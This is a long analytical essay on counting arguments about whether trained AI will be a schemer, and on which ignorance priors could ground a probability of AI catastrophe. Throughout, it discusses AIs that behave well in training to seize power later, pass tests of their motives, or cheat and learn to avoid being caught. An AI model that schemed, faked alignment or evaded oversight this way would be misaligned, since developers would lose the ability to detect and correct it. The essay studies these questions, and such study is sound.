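Much of the disagreement over survival stories is about alignment. Some people who expect alignment to fail argue that an AI could have an enormous number of goals, that very few of them are good for us, and that a trained AI will therefore probably have one of the others. This is a counting argument, an inference from the premise that more possible AIs have a property than lack it to the conclusion that a trained AI will probably have it. Dividing credence equally among so many goals puts the probability that alignment fails close to 100%, whereas dividing it equally between success and failure puts it at 50%.

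### Why there might be more schemers

The most carefully stated counting argument is about scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks what an AI might want if it makes plans, understands that developers are training it, and earns high reward (the score that training increases).

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. It might do well because its goal is to get gold coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always goes with the coins, such as round gold objects. But its goal might also be to fill the future with paperclips. It would then collect coins only because it expects that, if it performed badly, developers would change its goal before it had the power to act on it.

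The argument then runs as follows:

1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can get high reward with almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness.
3. So there are more possible schemers that get high reward than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Premise 2 is true only if scheming works, and Carlsmith isn't sure that it does, because training keeps changing the AI while it plays along. He compares this to stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine adjusts your brain to make you better at it. You might end up caring more about bricks than about the charity. If AIs expected something like this to happen to them, wanting paperclips would give them little reason to collect coins, and most of the supposed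 schemers would drop out of the count.

The step from 3 to 4 is harder to justify. Developers train models by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes a long series of small changes to a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. If SGD were equally likely to produce any of the high-reward models, it would probably produce one of the more numerous kind. But SGD may favour one kind over another, and then it's unclear what we can infer from how many models of each kind there are.

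Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner when we don't know what food he likes. Suppose his area has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. If we treat every restaurant as equally likely, the probability that he ate Chinese food is 83%. If we treat every cuisine as equally likely, it is 33%. The number of restaurants matters somewhat, because a cuisine with more restaurants is more likely to have a very good one, but someone who loves Mexican food will still go to the Mexican restaurant.

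Counting goals can also make a small obstacle look large. Carlsmith uses a made-up example with 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal that gets high reward. If each training step can halve the range of possible goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel out that ratio, and he has heard that training a very large model may take more than a million. But the steps have to remove schemers in particular. Since schemers also get high reward, training can select against them only through some other difference, such as the extra thinking they have to do.

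### The hazy version

Carlsmith therefore doesn't rely on the strict argument and gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, at least if scheming is a good strategy. So unless we have a further reason to think training won't produce a schemer, we should give substantial weight to the possibility that it will.

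The number of goals still matters somewhat here. A model might also perform well in order to get raises for the staff who developed it. Carlsmith wouldn't give that possibility much weight, because it requires one peculiar goal, whereas many different goals could lead to scheming.

He admits that the argument is unprincipled, and he worries that he may find it convincing only because the people around him take scheming seriously. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human AI that developers have trained by standard methods and that pursues goals coherently, and he says the number comes from his gut. The hazy argument can't settle a dispute between someone who says 25% and someone who says 2%, because both could claim to be giving the possibility substantial weight.

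### Most goals and most arrangements of atoms

A broader counting argument leaves out the details of training. On this argument, far fewer goals would be safe for us than unsafe, so giving an AI a safe one could be hard. Carlsmith describes this as one of the most basic worries about AI. He replies that most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, yet people build cars, so the rarity of an outcome matters much less if someone is aiming for it. The argument about scheming is meant to be an improvement because it is limited to AIs that get high reward, which are the ones the developers' efforts wouldn't rule out.

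It is also unclear how to count. Someone can list objects an AI might want to make, such as paperclips and staples, but she can also list goals that include helping people, such as "help people", "help people and plant trees" and "help people and study beetles". Both lists are infinite, so neither is longer in any ordinary sense. As Carlsmith notes, we need a measure, a rule for how much weight each region of possible goals gets. Dangerous goals may get most of the weight on every sensible measure, but someone has to choose the measure and defend it.

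The argument that most arrangements of the solar system's atoms are of no value to humans is weaker still. Most arrangements contain no paperclips or computers either. An AI with any goal would move atoms into the rare arrangements that serve it, so a random arrangement is a poor model of what the AI would do. To show that we are in danger, one has to argue that an AI would want to use the things we need and could take them. That may be true, but counting arrangements of atoms doesn't help to show it.

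### The parallel argument about overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) tested the counting argument on a question whose answer we know. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, learns from examples. It overfits if it gets those examples right but does badly on new ones. Belrose and Pope point out that a network has to do something fairly specific to get new examples right, while an overfitting network can do almost anything with them. More of the possible networks therefore overfit than don't, and the counting argument implies that we should expect training to produce one that does.

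Their example is a network, from work by Caballero and colleagues, that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 of the pairs. If a function is any way of assigning one of the 19,999 sums to each pair, then about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 training problems right.

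One of these functions picked at random would, on average, solve only about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million remaining problems, because each answer would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of the functions get more than half of the new problems right, but the result was too small for standard mathematical software to handle. Yet networks trained on such problems do learn to solve new ones.

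Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so these functions can't be left out of the count as impossible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks on purpose by rewarding a network for doing badly on examples outside its training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but got less than 53% right on new data, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%, although it passed close to many of these bad networks on the way. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should do worse on new examples, since they can represent more functions that fail there. Belrose and Pope report that, with suitable settings, larger networks usually do better and never do worse.

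They conclude that both arguments rest on the principle of indifference, and that we should reject it. Coins and dice seem to support the principle only because people make them to give each side an equal chance. If we applied the principle to every position in which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to keep landing on their corners.

The overfitting argument makes the same mistake as treating every sequence of colours from an urn as equally likely, which stops us learning anything from the balls already drawn. Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example with 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. If every way of colouring the rest black or white is equally likely, the probability that all the ravens are black is 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰. Similarly, if every function were equally likely, a network could learn nothing about any other sum from the 992 training problems. Networks do learn,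 so SGD can't be choosing among functions with equal probability, and Belrose and Pope are clearly right on this point.

### Huemer's restriction

Equal shares may still be right in some cases. The philosopher Michael Huemer accepts the principle of indifference but restricts where we may apply it. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), he argues that we should give equal probabilities to the possibilities that come first in the order of explanation. Causes come before their effects, for example, and parts come before wholes.

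In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Treating the lamp's two states as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that it is on, while treating the marble's three possible colors as equally likely gives 1/3. The marble's color explains the lamp's state, not the other way around, so Huemer says that 1/3 is correct, and most people would agree.

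He settles the conflict between duration and speed in the same way. Sue has driven 100 miles in between one and two hours. Her speed explains how long the trip took, so we should spread credence evenly over her possible speeds. The probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is then 2/3.

The restriction also allows learning from experience. If each raven has the same unknown chance of being black, that chance helps explain the colours we see. Huemer would therefore spread credence evenly over the possible chances rather than over the possible lists of colours, which leads to Laplace's rule of succession. After 100 black ravens, the probability that the other 900 are all black is 101/1,001, or about 10%.

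Huemer's view could be used to defend the argument about scheming, but not the one about overfitting. A network's answers to addition problems are behaviour, and something more basic explains them, so we shouldn't give every set of answers the same probability. But if an AI's goal explains its behaviour, giving every goal the same probability might be legitimate. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they think many people who worry about scheming implicitly rely on something like it.

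Even at the most basic level, someone has to decide how to divide up the possibilities. In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson objects that Huemer's defence of learning from experience works only for some divisions. Suppose a process has produced outcome A every time so far. It may have a fixed chance of producing A, or it may have had a fixed chance until now and will never produce A again. Both hypotheses fit the past equally well, so if they start out equally likely, they stay equally likely however long the record is, and the probability that the next outcome is A never rises much above 1/2.

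An AI that is honest and an AI that is honest until it can seize power are related in the same way. Both would behave well throughout training, so if we start by giving them equal probability, good behaviour in training leaves them equally probable. Huemer's restriction doesn't tell us whether to start with equal probabilities. To tell the two apart, we would have to find some other difference that could show up in training or in an inspection of the AI's workings.

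### Do goals explain what an AI does?

Belrose and Pope also deny that goals are basic. They expect AIs to learn many habits suited to particular situations, because training usually gets better results by shaping a whole network for its task. On their view, when we say that such an AI has a goal, we are summarising its behaviour, not identifying its cause. People who count goals often picture an AI with a slot for its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, which would make it easy to swap paperclips for staples. But a system that could pursue any goal would have to keep a great deal of information that is useless for its current one.

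Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit goal inside a system may not matter as much as people fear. They imagine a hospital program that uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. They think that, with enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that fool the scoring system, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than blackmailing the management into cancelling all surgery. Following such a plan would make the hospital useless, but the program wouldn't be scheming. They concede that a real AI's internal search would probably look quite different.

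Belrose and Pope also discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots catch the same insects, so natural selection can't favor one over the other. Fodor took this as a reason to doubt the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at, and that selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

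This is much less reassuring about AI, because goals that produce the same behavior in training can produce different behavior elsewhere. A frog that aims to catch flies and one that aims to catch black dots will act differently if the pond fills with black dots that aren't flies. Evolution shaped people to have children, yet South Korea's fertility rate has fallen below one child per woman. For an AI, the dangerous situation is one in which it really could take power, and training can't easily include that situation.

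Carlsmith also thinks Belrose and Pope's view leaves out the obvious fact that people make plans to get what they want. He might buy a plane ticket, for example, because he wants to go to New York and knows the ticket will get him there. If future AIs plan in the same way, their goals will explain at least some of their behaviour.

He is probably right, but that isn't enough to justify counting goals. Huemer's rule is to go back as far as the explanation goes. Even if the goal explains the behaviour, the goal has causes too, including the training data, the reward and the network's initial parameters, so we should go from the goal back to the training, just as we went from the lamp to the marble. We know a good deal about what developers do in training and why, so equal shares are no longer the natural starting point.

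### Was it wrong to expect overfitting?

Carlsmith's main reply to Belrose and Pope is that, before anyone had trained a large network, it would have been reasonable to think overfitting quite likely. He extends the restaurant example to explain why. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and a single Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should give a substantial probability to his having eaten Chinese food. We then learn that last week he could choose from 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Counting the options would have led us to expect a cinema visit, but Carlsmith doesn't think this mistake should make us much less inclined to expect Chinese food.

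He also asks what the critics would use instead of equal shares. If we know only that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, we would all give any particular resident a low probability of being the murderer. Nobody designed the town to work like a die, so Belrose and Pope's explanation of why equal shares work for dice doesn't cover this case. This is a good challenge, but the space of possible goals has no natural list like the town's list of residents.

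How much the failure matters depends on how much we trusted counting beforehand. Suppose someone gives an even chance to the claim that training usually produces whatever is most numerous. She thinks overfitting is 99% likely if the claim is true and 50% likely if it is false. When she learns that networks don't overfit, her credence in the claim falls from 50% to about 2%. She should then give up the strict argument, but she has learned only that counting is a bad guide, and she still doesn't know whether training favours schemers.

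Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Carlsmith's 25% assumes an AI that already pursues goals coherently, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. If they were, moving from 25% to 0.1% would take evidence 333 times more likely if AIs don't scheme than if they do. Refuting an argument for scheming can't provide evidence that strong. Belrose and Pope do offer some direct evidence, including that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. A schemer, by contrast, has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. But they present this evidence very briefly, and it would need to be much stronger to support such a low number.

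Others object that deep learning's success partly reflects developers' skill, as well as what networks naturally do. Researchers spent years learning how to prevent overfitting, and when a network generalises badly, developers can look for a gap in the training data, fill it, and try again. Having a solution to overfitting now doesn't show that the problem was never likely, and we don't yet have a comparable solution for scheming.

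The point about larger networks counts somewhat against this objection, since nobody designed larger networks as a remedy for overfitting. The objection is stronger when applied to testing. Developers can detect overfitting just by giving a network examples it hasn't seen. But a schemer, as Carlsmith stresses, would try to pass any test of its motives, so developers could fail to prevent scheming and not find out.

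### What should we count?

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had seen a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, thinks the mistake is instead that both arguments count the wrong things. SGD adjusts parameters rather than searching through a list of functions, and many different parameter settings can produce the same function. To predict what training will produce, we would at least need to know how much of the parameter space leads to scheming. Turner thinks nobody understands networks well enough to know this, so the existing counting arguments provide practically no evidence.

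He limits this conclusion to AIs that learn to predict text and then receive light training on human feedback. He doesn't apply it to AIs that developers deliberately train to act on their own, so it doesn't cover many of the systems companies now want to build.

Counting settings can reverse the result of counting functions. Suppose a program consists of 20 bits, and every setting of those bits is equally likely. A simple function that needs only 5 bits leaves the other 15 free, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, settings produce it. Only one setting produces a complicated function that needs all 20 bits. Even if there are 1,000 complicated functions for every simple one, the simple function is about 33 times as likely as all 1,000 together.

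Carlsmith cites experiments by Chris Mingard and colleagues suggesting that randomly chosen parameters in real neural networks produce simple functions more often than complicated ones. The rule for addition is far simpler than a table of 100 million arbitrary answers, so someone counting parameter settings could correctly predict that networks will learn to add.

| What gets equal weight | Prediction about overfitting | Prediction about scheming |
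|---|---|---|
| Every function that fits the training data | Almost certain, which is false | Unclear, because a function isn't labelled with a goal |
| Every goal that could lead to high reward | None | Almost certain, if scheming works |
| Every setting of the parameters that gets high reward | Unlikely, if simple functions have more settings | Unknown |

Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, defend a counting argument corrected in this way. The overfitting parallel doesn't refute the corrected argument, because that argument no longer predicts overfitting. Another commenter explains how it might still predict scheming. A program that contains "the goal is" and then reads whatever random bits come next is shorter than one that contains "the goal is helpfulness". If the AI is clever enough to scheme, almost any goal will lead it to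 give the right answers in training, so the shorter program does just as well there.

Whether this works depends on how much capacity the shorter goal saves. Carlsmith's rough calculation assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 of them. Honesty then takes up at most a millionth of its capacity. The model needs the concept anyway to understand people, so using it as a goal takes even less extra capacity. A schemer also has to work out why it should behave well and keep checking for chances to escape. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra work outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, which would make training favour non-schemers, but he thinks both effects may be too small to matter.

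By this stage, the argument is about what training rewards and how networks store information. Those are questions for experiments, and the number of possible goals no longer matters much. A critic in the same discussion asks why anyone would still call it a counting argument. If some possibilities are much more probable than others, we have to weight them by probability, and someone who already knows the weights learns nothing more from the fact that most of the possibilities are bad.

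### The goals that training produces

Counting arguments remain popular in a less technical form. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes the question of why an AI would pursue any goal other than what its developers trained it to pursue. The answer given there, which a commenter quotes in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, is "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

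The same commenter compares this with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, published in 2023. They trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else, so performing well in training didn't guarantee that it had learned the intended goal. But when the researchers moved the coin to a random place in a couple of per cent of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin, and not any of the vast number of strange goals that would have fitted those games equally well.

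This is evidence that when training misses the intended goal, it tends to miss by a little, in a direction that people can understand and correct. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because a program that plays a simple video game can't form a plan to deceive anyone. Language models trained to follow instructions in one language can also follow them in others. That is a more impressive case of learning what people wanted, but it too may be little evidence about an AI that knows it could take power.

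The cheating models that Christiano describes fit the same pattern. A model that cheats to get a high score is pursuing something very close to what training rewards, so its goal doesn't look like a random draw from all possible goals. The cheating also isn't scheming unless the model wants the score as a means to gaining power later. Penalties can teach a model to avoid being caught, which is still worrying, but that worry doesn't depend on the number of possible goals.

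In a forum discussion of counting arguments in May 2026, one participant compared AIs to animals. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common, because legs are useful and evolution kept producing them. We don't know whether training will reliably produce AIs that don't kill people once developers select for that trait, as evolution did with legs, or whether the trait is much harder to get.

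His opponent in the discussion thought that counting is still informative. As an illustration, he put the chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. He raised this to about 20% because developers start by training models on human text, and then to perhaps 50% because of the further training they do afterwards. He said these were the first numbers that came into his head. But an estimate that rises from 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ to 50% must depend almost entirely on beliefs about training.

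## Is any ignorance prior defensible?

A starting probability matters more to someone who has few firm beliefs about how AI training works. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several starting points that are more careful than splitting probability equally over whatever list of possibilities comes to mind. We can apply each to the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century.

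### Invariance and Jeffreys's prior

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) starts from the requirement that people with the same relevant information should assign the same prior probabilities, which is hard to reject. So if two problems differ only in a way we know nothing about, our prior should have the same form in both. Applying this requirement to a change in the unit of time gives the 1/λ prior for rates. Jaynes calls this approach "indifference between problems, rather than indifference between events".

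Jaynes treats an unknown chance, such as the chance that a major invention causes a catastrophe, in a similar way. He imagines a large population whose members have read different newspapers and hold different beliefs about the chance. They all then receive the same new evidence, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. He calls the population completely ignorant if the overall spread of opinion looks the same afterwards, even though everyone has changed their mind. If the factor is 10, people whose odds were between 1 to 100 and 1 to 10 move to between 1 to 10 and even odds. The spread stays the same only if the same number of people began in every tenfold range of odds.

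The tenfold ranges never end, so the total weight is infinite, as it was for the 1/λ prior. This causes no problem once a record contains at least one success and one failure, because the probability of success on the next trial is then the observed frequency. But the records people use for AI contain only one or the other. After 100 inventions without a catastrophe, practically all the weight is on chances close to zero, and after 12 successor species that replaced their predecessors, it is on chances close to one.

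Jaynes counts this as an advantage. If one sample of an unknown chemical dissolves in water, we conclude that other samples will too, while Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance. But we conclude this because we know that samples of the same compound behave alike, and we don't know that about inventions. Jaynes adds that Laplace's uniform prior suits someone who already knows that both outcomes are physically possible. So the choice between the two priors depends on what we already know about the subject.

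Harold Jeffreys proposed a more general recipe. It starts from a statistical model, which gives the probability of each possible result for each value of the unknown quantity. Values that the data could easily distinguish from their neighbours get more credence. The resulting prior doesn't depend on how we describe the quantity, so the recipe avoids the cube factory's conflict between length and volume. For an unknown chance of success and a fixed number of trials, it gives a probability of (*S* + 1/2)/(*T* + 1) that the next trial succeeds.

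| Prior for the unknown chance | Before any cases | After 0 catastrophes in 100 inventions | After 12 replacements in 12 successions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's even spread | 50% | 1.0% | 92.9% |
| Jeffreys's recipe | 50% | 0.5% | 96.2% |
| Jaynes's complete ignorance | Undefined | Practically 0% | Practically 100% |

Jeffreys's recipe needs a model that includes the plan for collecting the data. The figures in the second row are based on a plan to look at a number of inventions fixed in advance. If the plan was to keep counting until an invention causes a catastrophe, which is closer to how history works, the recipe puts infinite weight on chances near zero, and the same 100 inventions give no usable probability.

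Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) shows that invariance requirements can also be too strong. The less we know, the more ways of redescribing a problem should make no difference to us, and these requirements soon conflict. Suppose we know only that a quantity *x* lies between 0 and 1. We could equally describe it by 1 − *x* or by 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²), which also run from 0 to 1. Applying either transformation twice returns *x*, so neither *x* nor its redescription is more basic.

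If the prior has the same form for *x* and 1 − *x*, the range from 0 to 0.2 must be as probable as the range from 0.8 to 1. If it also has the same form under the more complicated description, the range from 0 to 0.2 must be as probable as the range from 0.4 to 1. Both can be true only if the probability that *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.8 is zero. We can repeat the calculation with numbers other than 0.2 until no part of the range has any probability left.

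According to Norton, Jaynes admitted in 1973 that some problems leave so much unspecified that no prior can satisfy every invariance, but omitted this from his 2003 textbook. In the textbook's chapter *Ignorance priors and transformation groups*, he still calls the translation of information into priors the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

The question about AI this century has no accepted statistical model and no unit of measurement to change. We could swap the labels "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" and require the prior to stay the same, but that would repeat the argument from negation.

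### Maximum entropy

Ted Bunn defended Walter Wagner's fifty-fifty as the answer with the most entropy. The full rule is to choose the set of probabilities with the highest entropy among those that agree with what we know. Jaynes's main argument for it is that any other choice amounts to assuming something we have no information about. For example, if we know how often two things happen but nothing about any connection between them, the rule treats them as independent.

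We can still apply the rule when we have some information. Both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Suppose we accept that figure and assume that only such an AI could cause a catastrophe. The rule then leaves 10% for futures without such an AI and divides the other 90% equally among the outcomes we list for futures with it. If we list "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the probability of catastrophe is 45%. If we list "catastrophe", "good outcome" and "little change", it is 30%. The information lowers both answers slightly, but they still depend on which outcomes we list.

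For a quantity with a continuous range, we need a base measure instead of a list. A base measure sets how much weight each part of the range has before we use any information. Jaynes points out that if we know only the limits of the range, the prior with the highest entropy is the base measure. Choosing a base measure therefore means choosing an ignorance prior. Jaynes used invariance to find the base measure, so his method works only where invariance does.

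He also limits the rule to "testable" information, which means we can check whether a proposed prior agrees with it. A statement that a quantity has at least a 90% chance of exceeding 10 is testable, but the news that Jones was very pleased to hear that it might exceed 100 is not, even if we greatly respect Jones's judgement. Much of what people know about AI risk is like the news about Jones. A safety researcher's resignation or a model that cheats may well be relevant, but we can't turn either into a constraint on probabilities without first deciding how much it matters.

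Maximising entropy over the wrong things can also prevent learning. *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates*, a LessWrong post, describes Jaynes's "poorly informed robot", which learns nothing for the same reason as someone who treats every sequence of colours from an urn as equally likely. Maximising entropy is more useful when people already agree on the list of outcomes and have a few firm figures. It then fills in the rest without adding hidden assumptions.

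### Simpler hypotheses first

Some people give more credence to simpler hypotheses instead of dividing it equally. In Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a computer program, and a program *L* bits long gets a weight of 2^(−*L*), so every extra bit halves the weight.

We have good reason to favour some hypotheses from the start, because otherwise we can't learn from experience. In *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, Schwarz claims that a rational person without unusual evidence should be confident that the patterns she has observed will continue and that witnesses tell the truth. She must therefore begin with a low credence in sceptical scenarios. He adds that rationality arguably doesn't fix exactly how low that credence should be.

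A simplicity prior can favour the hypothesis that an AI is honest over the hypothesis that it is honest until it can seize power, even though both predict the same good behaviour in training. If the words "until it can seize power" add 10 bits to the second hypothesis, it starts out 1,024 times less likely than the first, and good behaviour in training doesn't change that ratio.

But the length of a description depends on the language. Suppose a language has a short word, "sife", for "safe until it can seize power and dangerous afterwards", and another, "dafe", for "dangerous until it can seize power and safe afterwards". Its speakers can describe the treacherous AI in one word, but to describe an AI that is always safe, they have to say that it is sife until it can seize power and dafe afterwards. If this takes 10 more bits, they will start out nearly certain that the AI is treacherous,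 although they have the same evidence as we do. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with invented colour words.

Defenders reply that a program can translate one programming language into another, so the lengths differ by at most the length of the translator, and enough data will outweigh that fixed difference. This helps when data are plentiful, but we have no evidence about AI catastrophe strong enough to outweigh even a 20-bit translator, which can change the odds by a factor of about a million. More data from training wouldn't distinguish the two AIs above at all.

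One could insist on a language whose basic words match real divisions in nature. That seems reasonable, but choosing such a language requires knowing something about nature. It also doesn't give us a probability of AI catastrophe this century. To get one, we would have to add up the weights of all the programs that fit history so far and end in a catastrophe, and no algorithm can calculate those weights exactly.

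### Equal shares as the safest guess

In *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends equal shares without relying on symmetry. He argues that a person with no evidence who departs from equal shares risks being more inaccurate than she needs to be. His argument builds on James Joyce's proof that if someone's credences break the rules of probability, some other credences that obey those rules are certain to be more accurate.

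The Brier score, for example, is a common measure of inaccuracy. To calculate it, we compare each credence with 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, square the differences, and add them up. Lower scores are better.

| Credence in catastrophe | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.96 | 0.0002 | 1.96 |
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
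| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

A probability of 50% gives the best possible worst-case score, but only if there are two outcomes. Suppose the list is instead catastrophe, good outcome and little change. A person who keeps 50% for catastrophe and gives the others 25% each has a worst-case score of 0.875. Giving each outcome 1/3 improves it to 0.667.

Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the Principle of Indifference*, prefers to justify the principle by appeal to practical loss rather than inaccuracy, because he thinks the accuracy argument conflicts with the view that beliefs should depend only on evidence. On his approach, a person divides her credence equally among the most basic possibilities she can express. This fixes the list of possibilities for each person, but the list varies with vocabulary. Someone whose basic possibilities are extinction, disempowerment and neither would start with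 a probability of 2/3 for catastrophe.

It is also unclear why a person should care only about the worst case. Someone might reasonably accept a small risk of a terrible score for a good chance of an excellent one. Pettigrew has come to agree, and in *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020) he argues that people may give different weights to the best case, the worst case and the cases in between, and that different weights lead to different rational priors. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, the book in which he developed the idea, observes that for any prior there is some attitude to risk that permits it.

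Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objected that Pettigrew's original argument led to priors that rule out learning from experience. Pettigrew (2022), in *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively*, replies that rationality must permit such priors, even if we dislike the consequences, but that his theory no longer requires them. His work now supports allowing a very cautious person to start at 50% and, equally, a less cautious person to start at 1%.

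### A range instead of a number

A single number such as 50% doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Joyce has argued that sparse evidence doesn't justify a single precise number, and that a person's belief state should consist of all the probability assignments her evidence leaves open. She is more confident of one thing than another only if every assignment gives it a higher probability. An imprecise credence avoids choosing between 50% and 33%, because it can include both. If she has no evidence at all about AI catastrophe, her credence covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

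The philosopher Roger White replied with a puzzle about a coin, which we can adapt to AI. Suppose an oracle knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. She paints over both faces of a fair coin, then writes "catastrophe" on one and "no catastrophe" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. You toss the coin, and it lands with "catastrophe" facing up.

Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 1/2. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if a catastrophe is coming, so your credence in heads must equal your credence in a catastrophe. Either you become 50% confident of a catastrophe, or your credence in heads widens to the whole range from 0 to 1. White finds the second option absurd, because you know that the coin is fair and you would have ended up equally unsure of heads if it had landed the other way up.

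Joyce accepts the widening. He argues that the toss tied the coin to a question on which you have no evidence, so you can no longer treat heads as a fifty-fifty event. His reply is consistent. It also fits the probabilities, because a committee member who gives catastrophe 10% should give heads 10% after seeing how the coin landed.

Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, objects to very wide ranges for another reason. He thinks the more possible outcomes there are, the less confident we should be in any one of them. A range from 0 to 1 can't reflect this, because it stays the same however many outcomes there are. The argument is persuasive for a town with 1,000 suspects and one murderer, but less so for AI, where the same future can count as one outcome or ten.

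The worst problem with using the range as a starting point is that evidence never changes it. Suppose we find evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. A committee member who started at 1% moves to 9%, but another who started at 0.1% moves to 1%, another who started at 0.01% moves to 0.1%, and so on without end. The committee as a whole therefore covers the same range as before.

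We could leave out the extremes and start with a range from 0.1% to 99.9%. The same evidence would then raise the lower end to about 1%. But if we started the range at 1% instead of 0.1%, the updated lower end would be about ten times higher, as long as the probabilities are small. We would therefore have to justify the limits of the range instead of a single prior.

### Walley's bag of marbles

The statistician Peter Walley found a way to start with the whole range of probabilities and still learn from repeated cases. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, he considers a closed bag of coloured marbles about which we know nothing, not even which colours are possible. He proposes that our conclusions shouldn't depend on how we list the colours, and points out that objective Bayesian methods don't meet this requirement.

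Bernard's (2006) tutorial *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* uses Walley's example in which we draw six marbles: blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. Laplace's rule puts the probability of red on a later draw at 2/8, or 25%, if the categories are "red" and "not red". The usual extension of the rule to several categories gives 2/9, or 22%, if the categories are red, blue and green. If we add yellow, which we have not drawn, the probability of red falls to 20%.

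Walley's method uses a set of priors. Each prior adds the same total number *s* of imaginary draws to the record, but the set includes every possible way of dividing those draws among the colours. At one extreme, none of the imaginary draws is red, and at the other, they all are. If red has come up *S* times in *T* draws, its probability on the next draw therefore ranges from *S*/(*T* + *s*) to (*S* + *s*)/(*T* + *s*).

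People often set *s* to 1 or 2. With *s* = 2, the range for red is 1/8 to 3/8 (12.5% to 37.5%), whether we list two colours or twenty. Before the first draw, the range is 0 to 100%, and each draw narrows it. The other range never narrows, but this one does because every prior in Walley's set has the weight of only two draws, so a long record outweighs any of them.

We can apply the same formula to Alexander's two reference classes and to some of the variations on them.

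| Record | Cases | Times the outcome occurred | Walley's range, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as the only member of its class | 0 | 0 | 0 to 100% |
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 0 to 2.0% |
| Inventions, counting generously | 1,000 | 0 | 0 to 0.2% |
| Successor species | 12 | 12 | 85.7% to 100% |
| Successor species, counting a single clear case | 1 | 1 | 33.3% to 100% |

Walley's method gives the same answer however many categories we use, whereas the principle of indifference gave different answers for the three-way and five-way lists of futures. If we split catastrophe into extinction and disempowerment, the method uses the record of inventions to give each a probability of 0 to 2%, and it gives the same range for the two together. It therefore solves the problem of partition dependence, at least for repeated cases.

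The formula provides no basis for choosing which cases to count, and the ranges for inventions and successor species don't overlap. A person who can't choose between the two classes could report a range wide enough to cover both, but it would again run from 0 to 100%. The method also relies on the cases being alike, because it treats AI as another draw from the same population.

The start date still matters too. If we count each year without a catastrophe as one case, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years runs from 0 to about 23% when we start in 1956, and from 0 to about 90% when we start in late 2022. The lower end is zero for both start dates and will remain zero until a catastrophe happens, so until then we can't use this method to find out whether the risk is at least 1%.

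The choice of *s* has a smaller effect. With *s* = 1, the ranges become 0 to 1% for inventions and 92% to 100% for successor species. Of all the proposals, Walley's most clearly separates uncertainty due to having few cases from uncertainty about which cases to count.

### Ignorance without probabilities

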